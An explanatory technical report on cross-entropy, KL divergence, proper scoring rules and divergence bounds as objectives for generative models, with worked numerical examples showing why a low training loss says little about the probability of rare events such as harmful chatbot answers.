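# Cross-entropy as the training objective of generative models, and what it leaves unknown about rare events

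## What do entropy, cross-entropy and KL divergence measure?

A generative model is a probability distribution over possible data, such as texts, images or sensor readings, fitted to examples. Most language models, the programs behind chatbots, are trained to minimise the cross-entropy, which is the average over real data of −ln Q(x), where Q(x) is the probability the model assigns to the item x. A model with a low cross-entropy therefore assigns high probability to the things that usually occur. Rare events barely affect the average, so a model can reach a very low cross-entropy while getting their probabilities badly wrong. Some of these events matter a great deal for safety, such as a serious failure at a power plant or one dangerous answer from a chatbot among a million harmless ones.

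In this report, P is the true distribution that produced the data, and Q is the distribution the trained model defines. A is an event, meaning any set of outcomes. For human text, researchers know P only through the samples in their datasets.

A language model is a probability distribution over strings. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) gives an example with a single letter, in which the string of n a's has probability 2^−(n+1): one half for the empty string, a quarter for "a", an eighth for "aa". Sampling from this model means drawing strings at random with these probabilities, while evaluating it means computing the probability of a given string. A string of twenty a's has probability 2^−21, or about one in two million. Sampling would take about two million draws on average to produce it, but evaluation computes its probability in one step.

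Full-sized language models allow both sampling and computing the probability of a given output. People mostly sample from them, but *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) fixes the response in advance and computes its probability given the prompt. For image generators, according to *Statistical Inference for Generative Model Comparison* (2025), computing the probability is possible wherever one can run the generating process backwards from a finished image, as in normalizing flows and some diffusion models. A generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns random noise into images, yields samples but has no explicit formula for their probability, as *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (2021) notes. Even with a language model, each evaluation gives the probability of only one string, and an event such as "the answer is harmful" includes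 far too many strings for anyone to add up all their probabilities.

### The three quantities

The measures come from information theory, the field that Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, founded. They start from the surprise of an outcome, −ln P(x), which is zero for a certainty and grows as the outcome becomes less likely. Entropy is the average surprise over draws from P:

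H(P) = Σ P(x) · [−ln P(x)]

Suppose a distribution P gives a common outcome probability 0.9, an uncommon one 0.099 and a rare one 0.001. Their surprises are 0.105, 2.313 and 6.908. Multiplied by their probabilities, these become 0.0948, 0.2290 and 0.0069, which add up to an entropy of 0.3307. The rare outcome is by far the most surprising but contributes only 2 per cent of the total.

The unit is the nat with natural logarithms and the bit with base-2 logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits. In *Some Information Theory*, McAllester (2023) explains the bit with a uniform distribution over 256 values, whose entropy is 8 bits, or one byte, which is exactly the space a computer needs to record which value came up. The entropy of P in the example is 0.477 bits, so the best possible code for a long run of these outcomes uses, on average, a little under half a binary digit per outcome.

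Cross-entropy keeps the draws from P but takes the surprise from Q:

H(P, Q) = Σ P(x) · [−ln Q(x)]

Cross-entropy is the average code length when someone uses a code designed for Q on data from P. Suppose a model has Q = (0.9, 0.0999, 0.0001). It matches P on the common outcome, nearly matches it on the uncommon one, and gives the rare one a tenth of its true probability. Its cross-entropy is 0.3321 nats.

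The difference between the two figures, 0.0014 nats, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. It takes its name from the authors of a 1951 paper, *On information and sufficiency*, which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, in *Kullback–Leibler information*, lists as a source. The relation follows from adding and subtracting ln P(x) inside the average:

H(P, Q) = Σ P(x) · [−ln P(x) + ln P(x) − ln Q(x)] = H(P) + Σ P(x) · ln[P(x)/Q(x)] = H(P) + KL(P||Q)

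KL divergence is never negative. Since ln t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, the negative of the divergence, Σ P(x) · ln[Q(x)/P(x)], is at most Σ P(x) · [Q(x)/P(x) − 1], which is at most 1 − 1 = 0. The divergence is zero only when Q(x) = P(x) for every x. A model's cross-entropy is therefore never less than the entropy of P, and the KL divergence is the difference between the two.

A second model, Q′ = (0.85, 0.149, 0.001), gives the rare outcome its correct probability but is off by five percentage points on the common one. The table lists the terms of each divergence in nats. Because of rounding, the sum of the terms in a column may differ from the total shown by one in the last digit.

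| Outcome | P | Q | P·ln(P/Q) | Q′ | P·ln(P/Q′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.0514 |
| Uncommon | 0.099 | 0.0999 | −0.0009 | 0.149 | −0.0405 |
| Rare | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.0023 | 0.001 | 0 |
| KL divergence | | | 0.0014 | | 0.0110 |

The five-point error produces a KL divergence about eight times as large as the tenfold error does. Each term multiplies the logarithm of a ratio by the true probability, which is 0.001 for the rare outcome, so a factor of ten (ln 10 = 2.3) adds only 0.0023. The probability taken from the rare outcome went to the uncommon one, which lowers the total by 0.0009.

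The same imbalance appears in the slope that training follows. A neural network outputs a raw score for every outcome, and a normalising step turns the scores into probabilities. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) gives the slope of KL(P||Q) with respect to each score as Q(x) − P(x). This is −0.0009 for the rare outcome under Q and −0.05 for the common outcome under Q′, so training pushes more than fifty times as hard to correct the second error.

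For real data, the entropy H(P) is unknown, and so is the KL divergence. *A Study on the Evaluation of Generative Models* (2022) points out that samples are enough to estimate the cross-entropy, which gives the divergence up to a constant, H(P). Models can still be compared because this constant cancels. Q′ is 0.0096 nats worse than Q by either measure. But a cross-entropy of 0.3321 alone is not enough to determine whether the minimum, H(P), is 0.3307 or 0.25.

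Language-model researchers often quote perplexity, the exponential of the cross-entropy. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, interprets it as an effective number of branches, so a model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among ten continuations. In the example, P has a perplexity of 1.392, Q of 1.394 and Q′ of 1.407. The perplexities of P and Q differ by only 0.002, even though one of Q's probabilities is wrong by a factor of ten.

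### From one outcome to a whole text

Language models deal in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens there are roughly 10^470 possible texts of a hundred tokens, as Aboulalaâ calculates, so no model can list their probabilities. Instead it supplies, at each position, the probability of every possible next token given the text so far. The probability of the whole text is the product of these, and its logarithm is a sum:

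ln Q(x₁, …, x_T) = ln Q(x₁) + ln Q(x₂ | x₁) + … + ln Q(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

A text of three tokens with conditional probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has probability 0.01, and its surprise of 4.605 nats is the sum of the tokens' surprises, 0.693, 1.609 and 2.303. By the same chain rule, the KL divergence between two distributions P and Q over whole texts is the sum, over positions, of the expected divergence between their next-token distributions, averaged over contexts drawn from P.

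Small errors per token add up over a text, so a divergence is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is per token or per sequence. If a text consists of 1,000 independent draws from the three-outcome example, the divergence of Q grows from 0.0014 nats per draw to 1.4 nats for the whole text. The chance that the rare outcome appears at least once is 63 per cent under P but less than 10 per cent under Q.

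The rule also weights each context by how often it occurs under P, so errors after an unusual opening add almost nothing to the divergence for whole texts. If one text in a million contains a certain context, and the model's next-token distribution there diverges from P's by 5 nats, a very large error, the total rises by only 0.000005 nats.

### The two directions of the divergence

KL divergence is not symmetric. The forward direction, KL(P||Q), averages over real data and is the one cross-entropy contains. The reverse direction, KL(Q||P), averages over the model's own output. For the model Q above, the forward value is 0.0014 and the reverse value is 0.0007. For Q′, they are 0.0110 and 0.0123.

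The gap between the forward and reverse divergences becomes infinite when only one of the two distributions gives an outcome zero probability. A model with (0.9, 0.1, 0) gives zero probability to the rare outcome, which does occur under P. That outcome therefore has infinite surprise, and the model's forward divergence from P is infinite. Its reverse divergence is only 0.0010, because the model never produces the rare outcome. If the roles are exchanged, so that the truth is (0.9, 0.1, 0) and the model has (0.9, 0.099, 0.001), the model gives positive probability to an outcome that never happens. The forward divergence is then 0.0010 and the reverse divergence is infinite.

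A model flexible enough to match P exactly can bring the divergence to zero in both directions. Usually no exact match is possible, and the choice of direction then affects which model fits best. In *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) fitted a single bell-shaped distribution to data from a mixture of several. The fit with the lowest forward divergence gave no data point an extremely small probability, but it spread a lot of probability over regions that held no data. This is called mode-covering behaviour, where a mode is a peak of the distribution. Minimising the reverse divergence is mode-seeking, because it typically drives Q "to concentrate on a subset of the modes of P" (*Tracking large chemical reaction networks and rare events by neural networks*, 2025).

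Computing the reverse divergence requires the values of P, which samples alone do not provide. It can be used when P is itself a model, as in distillation, where a "student" network learns to match a "teacher". *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) observes that a student trained with the reverse divergence must put little probability on any token whose probability under the teacher approaches zero.

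A small forward divergence does not ensure that a model gives rare events the right probability. The penalty is infinite only if the model assigns zero probability to something that can happen under P. In the example, it is just 0.0014 nats when the model assigns a tenth of the true probability. Exact bounds limit how far the probability of a larger event can drift at a given divergence. The forward direction also penalises invented outcomes only lightly. Aboulalaâ supposes that at each position 3 per cent of a language model's probability lies on implausible tokens. A text of 500 tokens drawn from such a model is then almost certain to contain at least one of them.

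### Two meanings of "rare event"

An event A can be rare in the world that produced the data, meaning P(A) is small, or rare in the model's output, meaning Q(A) is small. Q(A) is an estimate of P(A) when someone uses the model to learn about the world, and it is the actual frequency of A when the model acts.

Forecasting and simulation depend on P(A), and the error that matters is the gap between P(A) and Q(A). The neural network in the chemical study above tracks a probability distribution over the states of a reacting system as it changes over time, and the study evaluates that distribution by its distance from 10,000 simulated trajectories. As another example, the three outcomes could describe a pump on any given day: it runs, it needs a repair, or it fails for good. An engineer who trusts Q expects a permanent failure once in 27 years, but the true rate is once in less than three years.

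For text, P describes how often people write something, which can differ from how often it happens. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) illustrates this with a coin biased towards heads. When a model completes a sentence about the toss, its probability for "heads" reflects how often writers mention heads, which need not match the coin's bias. A model tuned to give correct answers should say "heads" every time, since that guess is right most often, and its probability for the word then approaches 1, whatever the size of the bias. Wagner and Abend conclude that a user who wants the chance of an event should have the model state it in its answer instead of reading it off the token probabilities. They grant that token probabilities match the chances of events if the training data report events faithfully and at their true rates. Sensor logs may come close to meeting that condition,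 but text from the internet does not.

When a model is deployed as an assistant, or as an imitator of human behaviour, Q(A) is the probability that matters. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) define the risk of a query as the probability that the model's own answer to it is harmful, a definition that does not involve P. They note that at a million queries a day, a probability of one in a million per query means one harmful output a day on average. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) warn that a model may respond safely throughout a small beta test and still reveal dangerous information once it processes billions of requests.

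Q here is the distribution that generates the answers, which may differ from the one whose cross-entropy the developers measured. Further training on human preferences changes the distribution, and so do the sampling settings. For example, top-p sampling, a common setting, keeps the most probable tokens at each position, enough to make up 90 or 95 per cent of the probability, and discards the rest.

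The same numerical error can be dangerous or welcome, depending on how the model is used. Suppose the rare outcome is a harmful reply, which people write once in 1,000 times and the model once in 10,000. If the model is used to forecast human behaviour, it understates the danger tenfold. If it is used as an assistant, it writes harmful replies a tenth as often as the people it learned from, though at a million replies a day it would still write about 100 harmful ones.

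## Why are generative models trained to minimise cross-entropy?

Training adjusts a network's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine Q, to bring Q closer to P. The natural quantity to minimise is KL(P||Q), but developers cannot compute it without knowing P. They can estimate the cross-entropy from samples of P. The cross-entropy equals the divergence plus H(P), which does not depend on the parameters, so minimising one also minimises the other.

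Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, give this as the reason cross-entropy is used in practice, and add that it is an upper bound on the divergence. The bound holds for text and other discrete data because their entropy is never negative. It can be very loose. In the three-outcome example, the cross-entropy of Q is more than 200 times the divergence.

### Maximum likelihood

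Minimising cross-entropy on a dataset is the same as maximum likelihood, a much older method in statistics. The likelihood of a dataset is the probability the model gives it, which for independent samples is the product Q(x₁) · Q(x₂) · … · Q(xₙ). Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and dividing by −n gives the average surprise, which is the cross-entropy on that data. The model with the highest likelihood therefore has the lowest cross-entropy. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call maximum likelihood the most popular method for estimating distributions. They credit its success to the simple formulas it yields for many standard distributions and to its accuracy, which is the best possible for very large samples under mild conditions.

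Suppose 1,000 draws from the three-outcome example contain the common outcome 900 times, the uncommon one 99 times and the rare one once, exactly the true proportions. This dataset is about 58,000 times as probable under P as under Q′, which is off by five percentage points on the common outcome. It is only about four times as probable under P as under Q, which gives the rare outcome a tenth of its true probability. All the evidence against Q comes from the one rare draw. If that draw had produced the uncommon outcome instead, the data would be about 2.5 times as probable under Q as under P, and maximum likelihood would select Q.

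### Honest forecasts and the logarithm

The same formula has a second origin in weather forecasting. In 1950 the meteorologist Brier looked for a way to score probability forecasts that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. In general, a forecaster states a distribution Q, an outcome x occurs, and the forecaster receives a penalty S(Q, x). The scoring rule S is proper if a forecaster who believes P minimises the expected penalty by stating P, and strictly proper if stating anything else gives a higher expected penalty. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) traces the logarithmic score, −ln Q(x), to Good in 1952. This score is strictly proper because stating Q instead of P raises the expected penalty by exactly KL(P||Q), which is positive unless the two are equal.

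Some plausible scores fail this test. Gneiting and Raftery discuss one of them, the linear score, which is the probability Q(x) that the forecaster gave to the outcome x that occurred. With P = (0.9, 0.099, 0.001), a forecaster who honestly reports P expects a score of 0.9² + 0.099² + 0.001² = 0.820, but one who reports that the common outcome is certain expects 0.9. A model trained to maximise its average probability on the data, instead of its average log-probability, would therefore learn never to produce the uncommon or the rare outcome.

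Propriety also explains how one loss can train a language model on every context at once. Waghmare and Ziegel state a theorem for forecasts that depend on known information, such as the text so far. If the score is strictly proper, its average over all contexts is lowest exactly when the forecast equals the true conditional distribution in every context, except possibly in a set of contexts with probability zero. The result includes contexts that occur once in a billion texts, but it holds only at the exact minimum.

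Many other scores are strictly proper. The best known is Brier's, which can be written as Σ Q(y)² − 2Q(x), where the sum runs over all outcomes y. The logarithmic score differs from it by being local, which means that the penalty depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, studied such scores in order to show that designing an experiment for the most information is a special case of maximising expected utility. His theorem, as Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry (2012), in *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces*, state it for discrete outcomes, requires at least three possible outcomes. Every proper local score then has the form

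S(Q, x) = a(x) − λ ln Q(x), with λ > 0

where a(x) does not depend on the forecast and so has no effect on which forecast is best. For continuous outcomes, the theorem also needs regularity conditions. Waghmare and Ziegel state it for scores that are differentiable and depend on the density only at the observed point, and not on its slope there.

The proof for discrete outcomes is short if the score is differentiable. Let the penalty for outcome x be s_x(Q(x)), which depends only on the probability given to x. The expected penalty is Σ P(x) · s_x(Q(x)). Since probabilities add up to 1, a forecaster can only move probability from one outcome to another. For Q = P to be optimal, a tiny move from there must leave the expected penalty unchanged, so P(x) · s_x′(P(x)) must be the same for every outcome. Hold the probability of outcome 1 fixed and vary that of outcome 2, with outcome 3 absorbing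 the difference. The product for outcome 1 stays constant, so the product for outcome 2 must too. Hence t · s₂′(t) = −λ for some constant λ, and integrating gives s₂(t) = a − λ ln t. The argument fails with only two outcomes, because fixing one probability fixes the other, and in that case Brier's score is also local.

Locality makes the logarithmic score practical for text, because it needs only the probability of the text that occurred, while Brier's score would need a sum over every possible text. Locality also prevents forecasts from being ranked by how they divided probability among outcomes that did not occur. If the common outcome occurs, the forecasts Q = (0.9, 0.0999, 0.0001) and (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) both have a logarithmic score of 0.105, but Brier's score is −0.980 for Q and −0.985 for the other, where lower is better. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, argues from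 such "unfortunate" evaluations that forecasters should always include the logarithmic score.

Others reject locality as a requirement. Gneiting and Raftery note that atmospheric scientists have long preferred scores that give credit for near misses, so that a forecast of 20 degrees scores better than one of 5 when the temperature is 21. Words have no comparable scale, which makes the objection weaker for language models than for weather forecasts.

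Locality does not settle which score to train on when no model in the chosen family matches P. All strictly proper scores have the same optimum, but Waghmare and Ziegel note that they can rank imperfect forecasts differently, even with unlimited data. In *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026) tested how the choice of score affects TabPFN, a pre-trained network that predicts one column of a table from the others. They fine-tuned copies of it on different scores and evaluated each copy on all the scores. They found that a copy trained on one score did not always come first on that score. They also warn that two forecasts with similar expected scores may have very different tails.

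The choice of the logarithmic score also determines which distance training reduces. Many common distances between distributions P and Q are f-divergences, which compare the two through the ratio of their probabilities. Waghmare and Ziegel report that KL divergence is the only f-divergence that corresponds to a proper scoring rule. Developers cannot reduce any other f-divergence, such as total variation distance (the largest difference between the probabilities P and Q give to any one event), simply by minimising the average of a fixed penalty over samples.

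### Code length

Cross-entropy is an average code length, so a language model with lower cross-entropy can compress text better. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average number of extra bits needed when the code is designed for the model's distribution Q instead of the true distribution. Du lists this interpretation in bits as one advantage of the logarithmic score over non-local scores. Du also shows that a smooth change of variable, such as replacing a quantity with its logarithm, does not affect how the logarithmic score compares two forecasts, but may change which forecast the non-local scores in the study favour.

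Compression also shows how little a rare event affects cross-entropy. Suppose an outcome has a true probability of one in a million and the model gives it one in a billion. The ideal code for the outcome is about 20 bits long, and the model's code is about 30. The outcome occurs about once in a million items, so the extra ten bits add an average of a hundred-thousandth of a bit per item, too little to notice when compressing a large archive.

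### How training corrects an error

The effect on training follows from the slope of the loss, which is Q(i) − P(i) for the network's raw score for outcome i. To derive it, write zᵢ for that score, called a logit. The normalising step, called softmax, is

Q(i) = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

When outcome k occurs, the loss is

−ln Q(k) = −z_k + ln Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

The second term has slope e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ) with respect to zᵢ, which is Q(i). The first term contributes −1 if i is the outcome that occurred and 0 otherwise. The slope is therefore Q(i) − 1 with probability P(i), and Q(i) the rest of the time. Its average is

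P(i) · [Q(i) − 1] + [1 − P(i)] · Q(i) = Q(i) − P(i)

Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, moves each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. The average push on an outcome's logit is P(i) − Q(i), the true probability minus the model's, so it depends on the absolute error rather than the relative error. For the outcome with a true probability of 10⁻⁶ and a model probability of 10⁻⁹, the push is 0.999 × 10⁻⁶. If another outcome has a true probability of 0.30 and the model gives it 0.31, the push on its logit is 0.01 downwards. That is about 10,000 times as strong, although the model is wrong by only 3 per cent there and by a factor of a thousand on the rare outcome. If the model gave the rare outcome 10⁻¹² or even 10⁻²⁰, the push would still be about one millionth.

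The penalty for a probability of zero is infinite, but softmax reaches zero only in the limit of an infinitely low logit. Each further one-unit drop in the logit divides the probability by e, about 2.7, and raises the average loss by only about a millionth of a nat.

Gradient descent corrects such an error slowly. If each step could change the rare outcome's logit directly by the average update, with all other logits fixed, its probability would take about 6.9 million steps to rise from 10⁻⁹ to half its true value. Under the same assumptions, the error of 0.01 on the common outcome would halve in about three steps. Real training uses individual examples instead of the average. The update to the rare logit is then almost 1 upwards for the one example in a million where the outcome occurs, and 10⁻⁹ downwards for every other example. Nearly everything the model learns directly about the outcome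 therefore comes from those few examples.

A neural network's logits all depend on the same parameters, so an update for a common outcome also shifts the logits of rare ones. As a result, a model may estimate the probability of an unusual pump failure well because that failure resembles more frequent ones, or badly because the resemblance is misleading. Developers also rescale the gradient. Chen and colleagues prove, for a simplified language model, that normalising the gradient gives a better guarantee against assigning far too little probability to responses that occur in the data. Rescaling changes how fast training corrects an error, but it does not change how cross-entropy is calculated, so the error on the rare outcome still adds only about six millionths of a nat.

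### The objective in different kinds of model

Autoregressive models, which include most language models, generate data piece by piece and are trained to minimise the exact cross-entropy. During training, the network always receives the real preceding tokens, and its loss on a text is the sum of the tokens' surprises.

A normalising flow also allows exact computation. It uses an invertible function f that turns data into simple random noise, and its log-density is

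ln Q(x) = ln q₀(f(x)) + ln |det J(x)|

where q₀ is the density of the noise and the determinant of J, the matrix of derivatives of f, measures how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x. If f halves a single number, for instance, the determinant is one half. The price of the exact formula is that every layer of the network must be invertible.

Variational autoencoders generate data from a hidden variable h, so Q(x) is a sum or integral over all values of h, usually too large to compute. A second network, the encoder, proposes a distribution r(h) for the hidden values that could have produced x. Training then minimises an upper bound on the surprise:

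−ln Q(x) ≤ −Σ r(h) · ln Q(x | h) + KL(r(h) || Q(h))

Suppose h has two equally likely values, under which x has probability 0.2 and 0.02. Then Q(x) = 0.11 and the surprise is 2.21 nats. If the encoder assigns probability 0.5 to each value, the bound is 2.76 nats. The gap of 0.55 nats is the divergence of the encoder's probabilities from the correct probabilities of h given x, which are 0.91 and 0.09. A better encoder can therefore lower the bound without any change in Q.

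Diffusion models add noise to data and train a network to remove it, at many different noise levels. The network learns the slope of the log-density, a method called score matching. Multiplying the density by a constant does not change this slope. As Waghmare and Ziegel explain, the aim is to avoid the normalising constant that makes a density add up to 1, which is often impossible to compute for a flexible model. The loss is a weighted sum of the squared errors at each noise level, and developers choose the weights. *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (Song, Durkan and colleagues, 2021) showed that one weighting makes this loss an upper bound on the cross-entropy, apart from a constant. Developers often choose other weightings because the images look better. *Understanding Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation* (Kingma and Gao, 2023) showed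 that some of these still correspond to a likelihood bound, but for data with added noise.

The noise matters for learning how often rare kinds of data occur. If two widely separated clusters of images have 99.9 and 0.1 per cent of the probability, the slope of the log-density inside each cluster is almost the same as if the clusters were equally common, so score matching on clean images gives little information about their shares. The slope depends much on the shares only when there is enough noise to blur the clusters together. A weighting that puts little emphasis on those noise levels can therefore leave the rare cluster's frequency poorly determined.

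In a generative adversarial network, one network, the discriminator, learns to tell real images from generated ones, and another, the generator, learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. The discriminator's loss is usually a cross-entropy, but it concerns the labels "real" and "generated". Neither network is trained on the cross-entropy between P and Q, because neither loss includes the probability that the generator gives to a real image.

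### Covering the data or dropping parts of it

The two directions of the divergence treat missing data very differently. Suppose a model drops a part of the data that has probability w under P, and reproduces the rest in the right proportions, so that Q(x) = P(x)/(1 − w) on everything it keeps. The ratio Q(x)/P(x) is then the same for all its output, and the reverse divergence is

KL(Q||P) = −ln(1 − w)

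If a model gives zero probability to a thousandth of the data and matches the relative frequencies of the rest, the reverse divergence is 0.001 nats. If it leaves out half the data, the reverse divergence is still only 0.69 nats. The forward divergence is infinite in both cases. Minimising cross-entropy is equivalent to minimising the forward divergence, so a model trained this way has to spread its probability over all the data.

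An adversarial network can also drop parts of the data with little penalty. With a perfect discriminator, its original form minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both P and Q with their average. Dropping a thousandth of the data adds about 0.0003 nats to this divergence.

However, a model can assign very little probability to rare data and still have a low forward divergence. If it assigns a total probability of one in a million, instead of zero, to a part that makes up a thousandth of the data, the forward divergence is only 0.006 nats.

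### After pre-training

Developers first train most chatbots to predict the next token in a large body of text by minimising cross-entropy, a stage called pre-training. In current practice, according to Chen and colleagues, developers then adapt the model to particular tasks, typically by reinforcement learning. Between these two stages, they often train the model further with the cross-entropy loss on selected examples of good answers. The model then approximates the distribution of those examples rather than that of the original text.

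Reinforcement learning breaks the link with a data distribution altogether. The model generates answers, a reward function rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more probable. A common form of the objective is to maximise

average reward − β · KL(Q||Q₀)

where Q₀ is the model before this stage and β sets how strongly training holds Q close to it. The divergence here is the reverse one. If the model is flexible enough, the best solution for a given prompt has probabilities proportional to Q₀(x) · e^(r(x)/β), where r(x) is the reward for answer x.

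Suppose Q₀ answers a certain prompt harmfully once in 1,000 times. Let β be 0.1, and let the reward be 1 for a harmless answer and 0 for a harmful one. In the best solution, the chance of a harmful answer falls to about one in 22 million. But if the reward function wrongly assigns 1.2 to the harmful answer, its chance rises to about one in 136. The pre-training loss is identical in both cases, so a developer cannot use it to determine which of the two models is in use.

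Choosing among several answers can change the frequencies even more. In best-of-N sampling, the system draws N answers and returns the one with the highest reward. If the pre-trained model gives the highest-reward answer once in 1,000 draws on average, the system returns it 63 per cent of the time at N = 1,000.

Results on useful tasks confirm that the pre-training loss is a limited guide to the final model. Chen and colleagues cite several studies in which a better next-token predictor did not perform better after further training. They also trained models on a graph reasoning task and found that the divergence from the data kept falling during training, while the success of best-of-N sampling at large N sometimes got worse. This experiment measured correct answers, not harmful ones, and did not measure how far reinforcement learning moves Q.

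Developers can still compute the cross-entropy of a finished chatbot on ordinary text, but the result measures how well the chatbot predicts that text, not how often it gives users harmful answers. The loss is still directly connected to P for models that people use without further training after cross-entropy training, such as a model of sensor readings that an engineer consults about pump failures.

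## How close to the true distribution does a low cross-entropy bring a model?

Cross-entropy is the entropy of the data plus the model's KL divergence from the true distribution, so a model with a low enough cross-entropy must be close to that distribution. Inequalities proved in the 1960s and 1970s use the divergence to limit the error in the model's probability for any event, but they require the divergence's value, which nobody knows for human text.

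### What a known divergence guarantees

The inequalities limit the total variation distance, the largest error in any one event's probability:

TV(P, Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)| = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The maximum is over all events A. The two expressions agree because the difference is largest when A is the set of all outcomes more likely under P than under Q. In the three-outcome example, where P = (0.9, 0.099, 0.001), the distance from P is 0.0009 for Q = (0.9, 0.0999, 0.0001) and 0.05 for Q′ = (0.85, 0.149, 0.001). If a grader gives each text a score between 0 and 1, the average scores of real texts and the model's texts also differ by at most TV(P, Q).

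Pinsker's inequality, which *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) traces to 1964, is

TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL(P||Q) / 2)

Q′ has a divergence of 0.0110 nats, which bounds its distance at 0.074; the actual distance is 0.05. Q has a divergence of 0.0014 nats, which gives a bound of 0.027, about thirty times the actual distance.

The proof needs only two outcomes, a reduction that *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) credits in its general form to Harremoës and Vajda. Take any event A and merge all the outcomes in it into one, and all the others into a second. Merging outcomes never increases the divergence, so with p = P(A) and q = Q(A),

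KL(P||Q) ≥ p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

Subtracting 2(p − q)² from the right-hand side gives a function of q that is zero at q = p and has slope (q − p) · [1/(q(1 − q)) − 4]. Since q(1 − q) is at most 1/4, the bracket is never negative. The function therefore falls until q reaches p and rises afterwards, so it is never below zero. Hence KL(P||Q) ≥ 2(p − q)² for every event, which is Pinsker's inequality.

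A divergence of 0.01 nats thus limits the error in any event's probability to 0.071. This is useful for common events. If an event has a true probability of 0.3, the model's probability lies between 0.23 and 0.37. The error can nearly reach this limit when an event has even odds. A model that gives a fair coin a 57 per cent chance of heads is off by 0.07, and its divergence is 0.0099 nats.

For an event with a probability of one in a million, the same guarantee allows the model any probability from zero to 0.071, about 70,000 times the true value. Pinsker's inequality alone guarantees an error below one in a million only if the divergence is below 2 × 10⁻¹² nats. Sharper bounds hold for a single rare event, but they still allow large relative errors.

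Pinsker's inequality stops being informative at 2 nats, where the bound reaches 1, the largest value the distance can have. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality of 1978 always stays below 1:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL(P||Q)))

The inequality 1 − TV² ≥ e^(−KL(P||Q)) follows from two bounds on the overlap S = Σ √(P(x) · Q(x)), which is 1 when the distributions are equal and 0 when they have no outcome in common. Since S = Σ P(x) · √(Q(x)/P(x)) and the logarithm is concave, ln S ≥ −KL(P||Q)/2, so S² ≥ e^(−KL(P||Q)). Summed over all outcomes, the smaller of P(x) and Q(x) gives 1 − TV and the larger gives 1 + TV. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, S² is at most the product of these sums, 1 − TV².

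| Divergence in nats | Pinsker | Bretagnolle–Huber |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.071 | 0.100 |
| 0.1 | 0.224 | 0.308 |
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.795 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.930 |
| 10 | 2.236 | 0.99998 |

According to *On f-Divergences* (2018), Pinsker's bound is the tighter one up to 1.594 nats and the Bretagnolle–Huber bound is tighter beyond that.

### The effect of length

Language-model researchers usually state losses per token. By the chain rule, a divergence of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a text of 1,000 tokens. Pinsker's bound on the total variation distance is then above 2, which is uninformative because that distance is never more than 1, and the Bretagnolle–Huber bound allows a distance of 0.99998. An event defined on whole texts, such as "the answer contains a dangerous instruction", could therefore have almost any probability under the model.

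A low average divergence still gives some guarantees for single tokens. If the average is 0.01 nats, the total variation distance between the true and predicted next-token distributions is at most 0.071 on average over real contexts. Since a divergence is never negative, at most 1 per cent of contexts can have a divergence of 1 nat or more, but the model's predictions in those contexts can be badly wrong.

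The bounds allow a large distance over long texts but do not imply one. Over 1,000 independent draws from the three-outcome example, the divergence of Q′ is 11 nats. P produces the common outcome about 900 times and Q′ about 850 times, so an observer who guesses "P" whenever the count is at least 877 is right about 99 per cent of the time for either source. The distance is therefore at least 0.98. A language model that matches P on 99 per cent of texts and loses 1 nat per token on the remaining 1 per cent has a similar divergence over 1,000 tokens, 10 nats. Its distance from P is only about 0.01, although it would practically never write any text from that 1 per cent.

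Chen and colleagues prove that a model's divergence from the true distribution can unavoidably grow with text length, even when the model has a single adjustable parameter. For any method of choosing the parameter from n training texts of length H, there is a true distribution that the model can represent for which the divergence is at least H/(4n) with a probability of at least 25 per cent. With 1,000 texts of 1,000 tokens, this lower bound is 0.25 nats, and with texts ten times as long it is 2.5 nats. When they trained networks on a graph reasoning task with three different lengths, the final divergence also rose in proportion to length, although a different measure, coverage, did not.

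### Limits from measured losses

Chen and colleagues could measure the divergence in that task because they knew the distribution that generated the data. For human text, the loss on held-out data (data not used in training) gives only a loose upper bound on it.

No model's cross-entropy can be below the entropy of the true distribution, so a model's divergence from that distribution is at least the amount by which its loss exceeds a better model's. For example, the loss of Q′ is 0.0096 nats higher than that of Q, and the divergence of Q′ is 0.0110 nats. This method gives no lower bound for the best model available.

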